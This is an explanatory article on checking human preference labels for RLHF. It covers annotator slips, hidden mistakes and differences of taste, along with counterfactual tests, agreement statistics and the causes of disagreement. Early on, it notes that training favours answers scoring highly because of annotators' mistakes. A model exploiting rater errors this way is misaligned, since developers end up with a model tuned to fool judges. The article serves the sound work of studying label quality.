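# Checking human preference labels for reinforcement learning from human feedback

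## What a preference label is and how it can be wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of which answer is better. Developers use it for qualities they cannot write down as a rule, such as whether an explanation is clear or a refusal tactful. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert describes preferences as "what we reach for when there is no right answer". Judging answers is also easier than writing them, so people can often pick the better of two answers even when they could have written neither.

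Suppose a user asks a chatbot how long hard-boiled eggs keep in the fridge, and there are two correct answers to compare. Answer A is "About a week." Answer B also gives a week, but it is five sentences long, with a friendly word at the start and a suggestion to write the date on the shells.

A preference label is a record of which of two model answers an annotator judged better. The annotator, a person paid or asked to judge such answers, reads the question and both answers before choosing. The developer collects many labels on different prompts and uses them to train a reward model, usually a language model with an extra layer that gives each answer a single number, its score. The language model in training then answers new prompts, and the reward model scores those answers without anyone having to read them. The training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, maximising the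 average score minus a penalty proportional to how far the model has drifted from its starting point. The annotators' mistakes reach the finished model through the scores, and training strongly favours answers that score highly because of those mistakes.

According to Lambert and Timbers (2026) in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, OpenAI's InstructGPT set the standard recipe in March 2022. OpenAI first trained the model to imitate answers that people had written, then built a reward model and used it to train the model further.

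A label can also record how strongly the annotator prefers an answer. Lambert's *Preference Data* shows a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work that has no midpoint, so annotators cannot mark a tie. Most developers discard the extra detail and train on the binary choice. According to Lambert's *Lecture 2*, Meta kept it for Llama 2, where a strong preference required a wider gap in scores, but dropped it for Llama 3 because the gains shrank at scale. On any of these scales, the label only compares the two answers. If both gave the wrong number of days, the annotator would still have to choose, and the less bad one would enter the data as "chosen".

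### From choices to scores

The usual formula for linking labels to scores dates from 1952 and carries the names of the statisticians Bradley and Terry. It gives each answer a score r and sets the chance that an annotator prefers A to B at

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

which is the logistic function of the difference in scores. Equal scores give 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, a gap of 3 about 95%. Only the gap counts, so adding ten to every score changes nothing.

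Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible under the reward model by minimising the sum of −log P over all labels. For a pair with many labels, the gap between the two rewards settles where the predicted share of choices matches the observed share. If 73 annotators in 100 pick B, its reward ends up 1 higher. Random errors can shrink this gap. If 90 in 100 would choose B on a careful reading, B leads by 2.2, but if one label in ten flips by accident, 82 in 100 favour B and its lead falls to 1.5. B still wins. Collecting more labels does not remove errors that all point the same way.

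*Conclusion*, the closing chapter of a Stanford textbook on learning from preferences, derives the formula from a random-utility model. In this model, each answer has a fixed worth, the annotator perceives that worth with some random error, and the annotator chooses the answer that looks better at that moment. The error must follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution to produce the logistic function. The model assumes that all annotators share one set of scores and differ only because of random error.

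People do not behave like that, and Lambert says that essentially none of the conditions that would justify a single score hold in RLHF. Preferences change during and after labelling, depend on how the question is framed, and can run in a circle when the choice is complex. They also have many dimensions, which the score reduces to one. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) adds that the formula was used to match players in games, and that it is unclear why it should also work for answers, since developers compare only a limited number of them, and those sparsely. Lambert nonetheless calls the formula "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". It is hard to object to when one answer is plainly better, but it fits less well for pairs like the eggs.

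### Who still does the labelling in 2026

Machines have taken over much of this work from people. Lambert, in *Lecture 7*, estimates that human preference data costs $1 to $10 or more per prompt, and that feedback from an AI judge (a language model that reads both answers and picks one) costs less than a cent. AI feedback became the default. Developers don't need a judge when a program can check the answer, such as whether a maths solution is correct or whether every sentence of a poem starts with the letter g. For questions in between, an AI judge can grade answers against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that prompt.

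Training recipes have moved the same way. Lambert and Timbers describe how DeepSeek R1, in January 2025, made reinforcement learning on checkable answers central to training. By 2026, several developers were training separate specialist models for mathematics, code and other domains, then distilling them into one model. None of the 2026 recipes they outline has a named stage for fitting a reward model to human choices, but a stage with a broader name could include that step.

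The leading laboratories still pay for human labels. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the jobs of its crowd workers, along with safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* includes human-preference data in the material for the later stages of training. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*, relays a report by the news site 404 Media that OpenAI employs "AI trainers" to help test and improve its results. The article's full headline adds that the trainers cheated with AI, so a label bought as human may not be human. Smaller firms can also use human preferences, since Google sells a service that tunes Gemini on a customer's preference pairs. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* recommends the service for subjective preferences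 that are hard to define.

People outside the companies don't know how much of the preference data behind the newest models is human. Lambert reports that academic work finds AI preference labels about as good as human ones, while frontier laboratories treat their human labels as a competitive advantage. He also cites later studies in which the best mixture sent the hard items to people and most of the rest to AI. He repeats a rule of thumb that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels are biased but have little noise. The next cases show that human labels are more biased than this rule suggests.

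### Four troubles behind a label

If one annotator prefers A on the eggs and another prefers B, one of them may have made a **slip**, such as clicking A when she liked B or skimming the answers, though the disagreement alone doesn't show this. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found a likely slip in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot answers from 0 to 100. One annotator gave an answer that merely repeated the prompt 47 on one occasion and 1, the sensible score, on another.

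An annotator makes a **mistake they cannot see** when they prefer a wrong answer without knowing it is wrong. Neither answer in the egg pair is wrong, but B would be if it said, in the same warm tone, that boiled eggs keep for three weeks. An annotator who doesn't know how long they keep will sincerely judge B more helpful, and will choose it again next month. Colleagues who know as little will agree. Nothing in the label itself reveals such a mistake, so experiments are needed to measure how often annotators approve wrong answers.

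When both answers are correct, the two annotators may have **different tastes**. One wants only the number, while the other likes the tip about writing on the shells. Both labels are accurate, and the problem arises when the developer merges them. If half the annotators strongly prefer A and half strongly prefer B, the formula gives A and B equal scores, just as it would if nobody had a preference. An apparent difference in taste can also come from reading the instructions differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another. In that case, the instructions need to be clarified before the disagreement is treated as one about values.

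There may also be **no preference** behind the choice. An annotator who thinks both answers are fine still has to pick one if the form doesn't allow ties. Survey researchers have known about this since 1964, when Philip Converse found that many people, asked the same political question at different times, gave answers with little relation to each other. In the starkest case in PRISM, an annotator scored an exchange in which a user says "Hello" and the chatbot offers to help, and gave it 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Other cases fall between no preference and a settled one. One person gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model, and may have found it balanced on one day and evasive on another.

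Ghafouri and colleagues sorted 44 cases from PRISM in which an annotator gave the same exchange scores at least 15 points apart. They attributed 25 to the annotator having no attitude, 14 to preferences made up on the spot, 4 to a failure in doing the task and 1 to a real but unsettled view. These shares are weak evidence about labels in general, because the sample included only inconsistent cases. The cases were also classified partly by subject, so a greeting was almost certain to be classified as "no attitude". In addition, the annotators were scoring single answers, and people may be more consistent when choosing between two answers side by side. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that people probably hold stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

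The four troubles leave different traces, and they respond differently to the commonest remedy, which is to buy more labels.

| Trouble | Same annotator, asked again | Other annotators | Effect of many more labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Usually corrects it | Mostly choose the other answer | Cancels out if slips are random |
| Mistake the annotator cannot see | Repeats it | Often make it too | Makes the wrong label look firmer |
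| Difference of taste | Gives the same label | Split, each side steadily | Yields an average that may suit neither side |
| No preference | May switch | Split without a pattern, or follow a cue such as which answer came first | Shows indifference, or teaches the cue |

Even the apparently harmless kind of noise may be biased in one direction. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 annotators rated how harmful various prompts were, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half rated prompts about 13 points less harmful, on a 100-point scale, than the other half did. They take this to mean that inconsistency makes the average rating more permissive. Part of the gap could be a ceiling effect, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

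### Counterfactual cases

Asking the same person again, or asking other people, will expose slips and missing preferences but not a mistake that everyone makes every time. To find that kind of mistake, somebody has to alter the answers and check whether the label changes. An item altered this way is called a counterfactual case. It is a copy of the original with one thing changed, and the designer knows beforehand whether the label should change.

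In one kind of test, the label should stay the same. If B is reworded but keeps its facts, length and friendliness, anyone who preferred it to A should still prefer it. An annotator who switches had no firm preference or wasn't reading closely. The rewording must keep those qualities, because an annotator who likes detail would have a good reason to switch if B were cut to two sentences.

In the other kind of test, the label should change. B now wrongly gives three weeks, so an annotator who chose it before should switch to A if the guidelines rank correctness above friendliness. One who stays with B has missed the error or thinks it unimportant. The test works only on annotators who first chose B, because those who chose A will choose A again whether or not they notice the error. An annotator whose choice of B was a matter of taste passes both tests. She still prefers the friendly answer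 when its wording changes and switches when it is wrong, which is good evidence that her original label reflected a real preference.

The idea comes from work on testing language-processing programs. In 2020, Matt Gardner and colleagues proposed contrast sets, in which experts make small edits to test items, usually in ways that change the right answer. The same year, Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues published CheckList, a collection of behavioural tests that includes edits that should leave a program's output unchanged and edits that should move it in a stated direction.

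Ghafouri and colleagues applied both kinds to people, using seven pairs of similar prompts in PluriHarms. In three pairs, the prompts had the same meaning but different wording, and the two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 observations. In the other four, the researchers judged one prompt more harmful, but raters scored the other as more harmful by over 15 points in 7.9% of 392 observations. With so few pairs, the percentages could be quite different for another seven.

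The widest gap was between one annotator's ratings of two requests for help pushing a nuclear reactor past its safety systems through its boron controls. She rated one 100 and the other 0. The authors treat the requests as equivalent and interpret the difference as a sign that she made up her preference on the spot. But one request mentions ignoring alarms and the other maximising power output, and someone who knows little about reactors could mistake the request about output for ordinary engineering. In that case, the 0 was a mistake she could not recognise, and explaining the prompt more clearly would help more than discarding her ratings.

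## Measuring how far annotators agree

Counterfactual cases take work to design, so most projects start with an easier check, which is to have several annotators label the same pairs and then count how often their labels match. A high count means that annotators are responding to something in the answers that other people also respond to, although they may all be wrong.

### The procedure

The project draws a random sample of its pairs and gives each one to at least two annotators, who label it independently. A hand-picked sample can mislead, because agreement depends heavily on how similar the two answers are. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest comparisons, which were between two summaries from the same model, and about 80% of the easiest, which were between a model's summary and a person's. Agreement reached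 about 95% when they discussed the comparisons, so a figure measured after discussion doesn't show how often people agree when they label alone.

Small samples give imprecise estimates of agreement. For *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a test set of 1,331 pairs of answers to legal questions, the researchers ran a double-blind recheck on 5% of the pairs and found agreement of around 80%. That sample is about 67 pairs, so the margin of error is nearly ten points either way. *Reward Lightning* (2026) describes a more reliable procedure for a set of 64,390 pairs of videos. The annotators went through calibration rounds until their agreement settled, and the researchers then measured it on a separate random sample of 1,000 pairs, which gives a margin of about three points.

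Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two annotators gave the same pair the same label. With three annotators per pair, a unanimous pair counts as 100% and a two-to-one split as a third, because only one of the three possible pairings of annotators matches. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 16 experts with at least a master's degree label 5,651 pairs of long research reports, with three labels per pair. The experts were unanimous on 57.8% of the pairs, and raw agreement was 71.4%.

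If the form allows ties, the project has to decide whether "A is better" and "no preference" count as a match. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) found 59% agreement when they counted such pairs as disagreements and 81% when a tie matched anything.

The last step is to break the agreement rate down by type of prompt. In *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, human agreement ranged from about 60% to 74% across 11 kinds of task. A project needs about 150 pairs of each type to estimate that type's agreement rate to within seven percentage points.

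These methods don't work for labels from ordinary users. ChatGPT, for example, sometimes shows people two answers to their own question and asks which they prefer. In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) point out that the platform cannot demand a second label on such a pair. They propose generating the two answers with different models, one stronger than the other, and estimating how attentive each user is from how often they pick the stronger model's answer.

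### Correcting for chance

Two annotators who toss coins will agree on half of all pairs. Cohen's kappa, the most common correction, measures how much of the remaining room the annotators have covered:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Chance agreement is the sum, across all options, of one annotator's rate of choosing an option times the other's. If both annotators choose A half the time and B half the time, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 50%. Observed agreement of 73% then gives a kappa of (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.46.

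Fleiss' kappa extends the correction for chance agreement to more than two annotators by pooling the share of labels they give to each category. Lv and colleagues report a kappa of 0.428, which is the value that 71.4% agreement gives when two labels are equally common. Kappa ranged from 0.348 for the arts to 0.503 for law and regulation, which fits their view that people can verify more in law than in art.

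Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly every label is the same. Suppose two annotators check 100 answers for factual errors, and each marks "no error" on 95. Both mark "no error" on 91 answers and "error" on 1, so they agree on 92%. Chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%. The annotators therefore exceed chance by 1.5 percentage points out of a possible 9.5, which gives a kappa of 0.16.

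Kappa can be low even when annotators agree on almost every item, if most of their answers fall into one category. *PairPref* (2026), a test of when a chatbot should use what it remembers about a user, had two annotators check its materials. On one question they agreed 99.25% of the time, and kappa was 0.985. On another they agreed 97.75% of the time, but the agreement expected by chance was 97.77%, so kappa was −0.010. Where both annotators used a single, identical answer for all 400 items, kappa was undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. The same effect occurs when language models act as judges. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), the judges had 84.3% raw agreement on whether answers stuck to their sources, but kappa was lower than on the other questions because 86% of the answers fell into one category.

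Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula with a different estimate of chance agreement. It assumes that annotators agree by chance only on items where they guess, and that they seldom guess when the labels are lopsided. With two categories, chance agreement is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of one category. In the error-checking example, that is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5%, so AC1 is (0.92 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095) = 0.91. AC1 and kappa are equal when the labels are balanced.

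AC1 suits a project that wants to know whether other annotators would give the same labels overall, when one category really is rare. It is a poor measure of whether annotators can find errors, because two people who each flagged 5 answers in 100 at random would still score about 0.90. The low kappa is the better warning here, because when one annotator flagged an answer, the other agreed only one time in five. It is safest to publish the four counts (91, 4, 4 and 1) alongside whichever statistic the project prefers.

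Plain kappa treats every disagreement alike, which wastes information when labels record strength. Weighted kappa compares the size of the gaps:

κ_w = 1 − (average squared gap between annotators) / (average squared gap expected by chance)

With quadratic weighted kappa, a four-point disagreement on a scale from 0 to 4 counts 16 times as much as a one-point disagreement. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) used this measure in *HelpSteer2* for a public NVIDIA dataset in which annotators scored answers on such a scale. It can understate disagreement in preference labels. If one annotator marks A slightly better and another marks B slightly better, the disagreement gets little weight, but a developer who trains on the binary choice gets opposite labels. That developer should also compute unweighted kappa on the direction of the choice.

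Krippendorff's alpha is the most flexible of these statistics. It equals 1 − D_o / D_e, where D_o is the average distance between labels on the same item and D_e is the average distance between labels drawn at random from the whole pool. The project chooses how to measure distance. For plain categories, the distance is 0 if two labels match and 1 if they differ, and for scores it is the squared difference. Alpha works with any number of annotators and with missing labels, so it fits the usual situation in which different people label different items. Like kappa, it is sensitive to lopsided labels, and it would also be about 0.16 in the error-checking example.

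Scores that bunch together can lower all of these measures except AC1. In HelpSteer2, kappa was initially 0.169 for coherence and 0.465 for helpfulness, and the average coherence score in the finished data was 3.64 out of 4. Bunching probably doesn't fully explain the low kappa for coherence, since Wang and colleagues also had to clarify whether coherence covered earlier turns of the conversation.

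### From agreement to accuracy

Agreement would reveal accuracy if annotators made their mistakes independently. Suppose every pair has a right label and each annotator finds it with probability p. Two annotators match when both are right or both are wrong, so agreement A and accuracy p are linked by

A = p² + (1 − p)², which gives p = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

Agreement of 73% then means that each annotator is right about 84% of the time, and agreement of 63% means about 76%. The equation has a second solution, in which annotators who are right only about 16% of the time also agree on 73% of pairs, so we have to assume that annotators do better than chance.

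The formula also assumes that both annotators are equally accurate. The 63% figure comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's account of its early preference data. It measures agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers, though people often quote it as agreement among crowdworkers. If the researchers were right 90% of the time, the crowdworkers would be right only about 66% of the time.

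The accuracy implied by an agreement rate also depends on how difficulty varies between pairs. If annotators are certain and correct on 46 pairs in 100 and guess at random on the other 54, they agree 73% of the time and are right equally often. If all pairs were equally hard and annotators erred independently, the same agreement rate would imply 84% accuracy. Something like random guessing does occur. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same side only 68% of the time.

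The same uncertainty affects claims about how accurate a reward model can be. Lv and colleagues call their 71.4% a practical upper bound for any model trained on the labels. That is right if their experts chose at random on the disputed pairs. If the experts made independent errors at the same rate on every pair, a perfect judge would match the majority label of three experts on about 92% of pairs, and their model, at 65.68%, would have much more room to improve.

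The inference from agreement to accuracy fails when annotators make the same mistakes. Suppose that in 20 pairs out of 100, the worse answer contains a polished error that fools every annotator, so they all agree on the wrong answer. If they also agree on 53 of the other 80 pairs, overall agreement is again 73%. The formula gives an accuracy of about 79% on those 80 pairs, but over all 100 the annotators are right only about 63% of the time.

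Anthropic's data probably contains an example of this. The company told its crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful", but they often preferred answers with broken web links, even though they could have found the problem by clicking. Anthropic had not expected the workers to do much fact-checking.

### Dropping disputed items

Many published agreement figures were calculated after the researchers had removed disagreements. Two annotators who label by tossing coins will agree on about half of their pairs. If the project deletes the other half, the remaining labels show perfect agreement and a kappa of 1. Keeping only the most similar labels for each pair has the same effect. When five annotators choose between two options, at least three always agree, so a project that keeps the three most similar labels will find unanimity even if all five tossed coins.

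*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) shows how much filtering can raise measured agreement. Three to five annotators compared each pair of answers on a six-step scale, and weighted kappa on the raw labels was 0.489. The researchers then kept the three most similar labels for each pair and removed the 10% of pairs on which even those three were more than two points apart, which raised kappa to 0.843. Removing pairs whose average rounded to zero, 22% of the samples, raised it to 0.878. Removing outliers improved agreement in the dataset, as the researchers conclude, but it did not improve the annotators' judgment.

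In the original HelpSteer2 scores, kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 as the team clarified its guidelines for awkward cases, kept only the three closest labels and removed annotators who often disagreed with others. Dropping the most disputed answers raised it to 0.791. By the end, the team had removed about half of all annotations. Clearer guidelines probably produced some real improvement, but the figures do not separate it from the effect of removing annotations.

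In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) included the disputed items and converted the HelpSteer2 scores into preferences by subtracting one answer's score from the other's. Weighted kappa was 0.389. For MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, it was 0.268. Some of the gap between 0.389 and 0.791 comes from the subtraction, because a difference between two scores includes the noise in both.

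Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) report an alpha of 0.701 for the *Omni-Reward* test set, which covers text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. They removed 15% of samples because the annotators reached no consensus, and do not state whether they computed alpha before or after the removal. The annotators were three of the paper's authors, working from a written criterion for each comparison. Hired annotators given a general instruction to judge helpfulness would be unlikely to agree as closely.

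There can be good reasons to train on the filtered labels, but to judge the annotators, readers need to know the level of agreement before filtering and the share of items removed.

### Scoring answers singly or choosing between two

Developers often prefer pairwise choices because they think people find it easier to compare two answers than to score one. Dsouza and Kovatchev tested this with 33 computer science students and 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's data. Two students judged each pair. They scored each answer separately from 1 to 5 and, at another time, chose between the two and marked how strongly they preferred their choice. Agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.48 for the scores and 0.43 for the choices. Without the most disputed items, it was 0.70 for the scores and 0.72 for the choices. Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence that choosing gives more reliable labels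 than scoring.

The two formats produced different labels. The preference implied by a student's scores matched that student's direct choice only 60% of the time, and the sets of heavily disputed items in the two formats overlapped by about a quarter. Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that the tasks may measure different things. They deliberately left "quality" undefined, which may also matter because a student could have applied one standard when scoring and another when comparing.

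Comparing two answers directly picks up differences that a coarse rating scale misses. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators scored both answers and then compared them. When both answers ended up with the same helpfulness score, the final preference labels still favoured one of them in 45.5% of cases. Separate scores, however, can record that both answers are bad.

Individual scores from a large crowd can be very noisy. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of whether AI assistants support people's control over their own decisions, 468 crowdworkers assessed 900 answers, with about five people assessing each one. Alpha between each person and the average of the others was 0.320. Averaging reduces noise, so two individual crowdworkers probably agreed even less.

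### Published figures side by side

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, reports 72.6% agreement among the annotators who produced the training data and 77.3% among a separate group. OpenAI gave only the first group a screening test, so screening did not visibly raise agreement. The highest figure in the table comes from *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which applied much the same filtering as *HelpSteer2-Preference* to a set four times as large.

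| Source | Agreement | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | 72% | Annotators with each other, choosing between summaries |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | About 63% | Researchers against crowdworkers; about 320 pairs |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | 72.6% ± 1.5; 77.3% ± 1.3 | Training annotators; separate group. Training annotators ranked 4 to 9 answers at a time |
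| Zhang and colleagues, MultiPref | Weighted kappa 0.268 | Four annotators per pair; disputed pairs kept |
| Zhang and colleagues, HelpSteer2 | Weighted kappa 0.389 | Preferences derived from single scores; disputed pairs kept |
| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer2-Preference | Weighted kappa 0.489, then 0.878 | Before and after filtering |
| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer3-Preference | Weighted kappa 0.890 | After filtering; specialist annotators for science, code and languages other than English |
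| Jin and colleagues | Alpha 0.701 | Three authors; 15% of samples removed for lack of consensus |
| *HumanAgencyBench* | Alpha 0.320 | Single scores; each crowdworker against the average of the others |
| Lv and colleagues | 71.4%; Fleiss' kappa 0.428 | Three experts per pair; both reports of high quality |
| *LegalRewardBench* | About 80% | Recheck of 5% of the finished pairs |

Few of these rows can be compared directly. MultiPref's 0.268 is close to 0.26, the balanced kappa for 63% agreement, but it also reflects disagreements about the strength of a preference. Anthropic measured its 63% after dropping comparisons in which the crowdworker expressed only the weakest preference, which should have removed many close calls. The company also suspected that the 320 pairs were a poor sample, because its reward model did several points worse on them than on the full test set.

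The InstructGPT and Lv figures use the same measure and are close, at roughly 73% and 71%. The experts in the later study had a harder task, because the researchers had discarded weak reports and kept the best two for each question. The experts would probably have agreed more often on pairs where one report was clearly worse.

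## Why annotators disagree

An agreement rate shows how often annotators disagree but not why. To look for reasons, Zhang and colleagues examined the individual annotators' labels from MultiPref and HelpSteer2. The datasets' creators had previously published only the combined labels.

A study of the MultiPref and HelpSteer2 datasets classed a pair of answers as diverging if annotators disagreed about which was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. MultiPref's annotators had recorded the strength of each preference. For HelpSteer2, the researchers inferred it from the gap between the two answers' scores, counting one point as slight and two or more as significant. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs were diverging, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2. Annotators held significant preferences in opposite directions on 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs,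 so these strong disagreements made up a larger share of the diverging pairs in HelpSteer2.

### Ten causes

Zhang and colleagues read 100 disputed pairs from each dataset and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten types in four classes. Disagreement over one pair can have several causes.

| Class | Cause of the dispute | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The request has more than one valid reading | 20% | 22% |
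| Style | Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
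| Errors | False statements or broken output | 14% | 24% |

Annotators sometimes disagree because both answers fit the request. When a user asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server, one answer described how robust and fast it was, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Annotators also disagree about length, as when one answer took 356 words to address whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift and the other took 53. They split over refusals when a user wanted ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government, and one answer declined while the other joined in enthusiastically. Other disagreements involve errors. For example, a user asked for an algorithm to find a generator in modular arithmetic, and one answer offered the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which lists prime numbers instead.

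The share of disagreements due to each cause depends heavily on the prompts. MultiPref takes some of its prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, which probably explains why a fifth of its disputes involve two kinds of refusal and none of HelpSteer2's do. A project that labels coding questions should expect different shares.

### How much of it is taste

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from annotators' individual preferences rather than their errors. They report that factors such as length, technical level or an underspecified prompt influenced over 75% of the disagreements.

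But "influenced by" is a weak standard. The percentages in each column add up to about 160, so many pairs have more than one cause. If the longer answer contains a mistake, one annotator may choose it for its detail while another rejects it for the mistake. That pair counts towards both length and errors, and the classification doesn't show whether either annotator would have chosen differently if someone had pointed out the mistake.

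The classification is also somewhat imprecise. Three authors independently sorted 50 further disputes from each dataset, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. This measure is strict, counting two people as agreeing only if they listed exactly the same causes. When overlapping lists received partial credit, alpha was 0.68 and 0.62. With samples of this size, the larger percentages are uncertain by about ten points, so the difference between 14% and 24% for errors could be chance.

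A more serious problem is that some causes of disagreement are much easier to see than others. Anyone can see that one answer is longer, and nearly every pair differs in length, including pairs on which annotators agree. A false statement is counted only if the person sorting the disagreements recognises it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that errors can be hard to detect, so the shares of disagreements they attribute to errors are best read as minimums.

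A sample of disagreements excludes errors that every annotator missed. Suppose two answers are identical except for a subtle error that makes one sound more impressive. Each annotator has a one-in-ten chance of spotting the error, and those who miss it prefer the flawed answer. Four annotators will all miss it 66% of the time, and the pair then counts as agreed. In most of the remaining cases, exactly one annotator catches the error and the other three outvote her. Someone reading those labels later could easily attribute her choice to taste.

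The study gives developers good reason to stop treating disagreement as random noise, which they do when they train a reward model on the majority label of a disputed pair. It is much weaker evidence that annotators seldom make mistakes.

### Different readings of the same word

Some disagreements that look like differences in taste come from ambiguous instructions. "Helpful" can mean informative or emotionally supportive, as described earlier, and Ghafouri and colleagues add a third reading, actionable. An annotator who always takes the word to mean informative will pass every consistency test, even if the developer meant something else. Her labels then reflect a real preference, but about the wrong quality. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore recommend interviewing annotators about how they understand the criterion. They also suggest differential item functioning analysis, a statistical method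 for finding items on which two groups differ more than their other answers would predict.

How much a clearer rule can help depends on the task. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, place labelling tasks on a scale from objective to subjective. Counting how often a name occurs in a document has one right answer, so any disagreement is a mistake. Identifying sexist language draws on people's experience and beliefs, so disagreement is worth keeping. The egg pair is partly objective and partly subjective, because anyone can check the number of days, but whether the tip about dating the shells is welcome is a matter of opinion.

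Kraus and Kroll also retell a warning about forcing agreement on a subjective task. UCLA researchers classifying violence on television focused so much on getting their annotators to agree that the agreed labels put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have accepted.

Annotators may not know which criterion they applied. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) inferred the criteria from 12,249 comparisons that 102 researchers made between AI answers to scientific questions. They estimated how an answer's chance of being chosen changes with one feature, with the others held fixed. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of citations, relative to the other answer, went with a 3.5-point lower chance of being chosen. The same increase in the variety of sources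 went with a 1.8-point higher chance. These effects are small and correlational, but a project with enough labels from each annotator could run the same analysis on each person to find who rewards length or citations when the others don't.

### What experts and crowd annotators look for

Annotators also disagree because one knows something the other doesn't. For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired experts in seven fields, including biology, law and history, to compare long answers and explain each choice in a paragraph. On a question about blood clots, an expert rejected an answer because it wrongly implied that blood thinners break clots up. An annotator without medical knowledge would have had no reason to object.

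Xu and colleagues compared 50 of these expert explanations with 50 from the crowd annotators who had judged WebGPT, an early OpenAI system that answered questions from web pages. The experts mentioned factual accuracy in 36 explanations and the crowd in 20. Completeness was the deciding factor in 12 expert explanations and 6 crowd explanations. Crowd annotators were much more likely than experts to choose an answer because it was concise or specific, qualities they could judge without knowing the subject. Ease of understanding was the most common deciding factor in both groups.

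The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The two groups judged different questions, with answers from different models. Explanations were optional for crowd workers, and the experts' explanations were about three times as long, which left more room to mention accuracy.

Experts also disagreed with each other. Fleiss' kappa was 0.40 in economics, 0.50 in physics, 0.52 in biology and 0.65 in history, with only two or three experts in each field. Xu and colleagues attribute this to experts weighing qualities such as completeness and clarity differently, and do not regard it as a failure by any of them. So hiring experts should reduce disputes that come from missing knowledge, but it won't make people weigh an answer's merits the same way.

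Project rules sometimes require annotators to rate answers they lack the expertise to judge. Contractors who checked answers from Google's Gemini used to have instructions to skip prompts that needed expertise they lacked. In late 2024 the contracting firm GlobalLogic told them to stop skipping and to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand", according to Android Authority, citing TechCrunch. Someone who can't read code would then be judging a programming answer by the prose around it, and two such annotators might well agree without either having assessed the code.

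### Time, fatigue and the labelling form

The experts in Xu's study reported spending 15 to 30 minutes on each question, but many annotators have far less time. A former worker for the platform Outlier described having five minutes to read an essay-length task, grade it and write feedback. The account comes from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, who surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15 of them between April and July 2025. Of those surveyed, 69% had a target time for each task, and more than half of that group said the target was often too short for accurate work. Some interviewees said they received no pay for time beyond the limit.

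The survey also points to unclear rules and inadequate training. Some 86% of respondents found the standards for staying in good standing somewhat or very unclear. The report's summary says that 87% regularly get tasks they aren't adequately trained for, but this includes people who get them about once a month. 46% get them several times a week or more. One fact-checker described instructions that were revised three or four times in quick succession. If two annotators label the same pair, one before a revision and one after, they can disagree even though both followed the rules.

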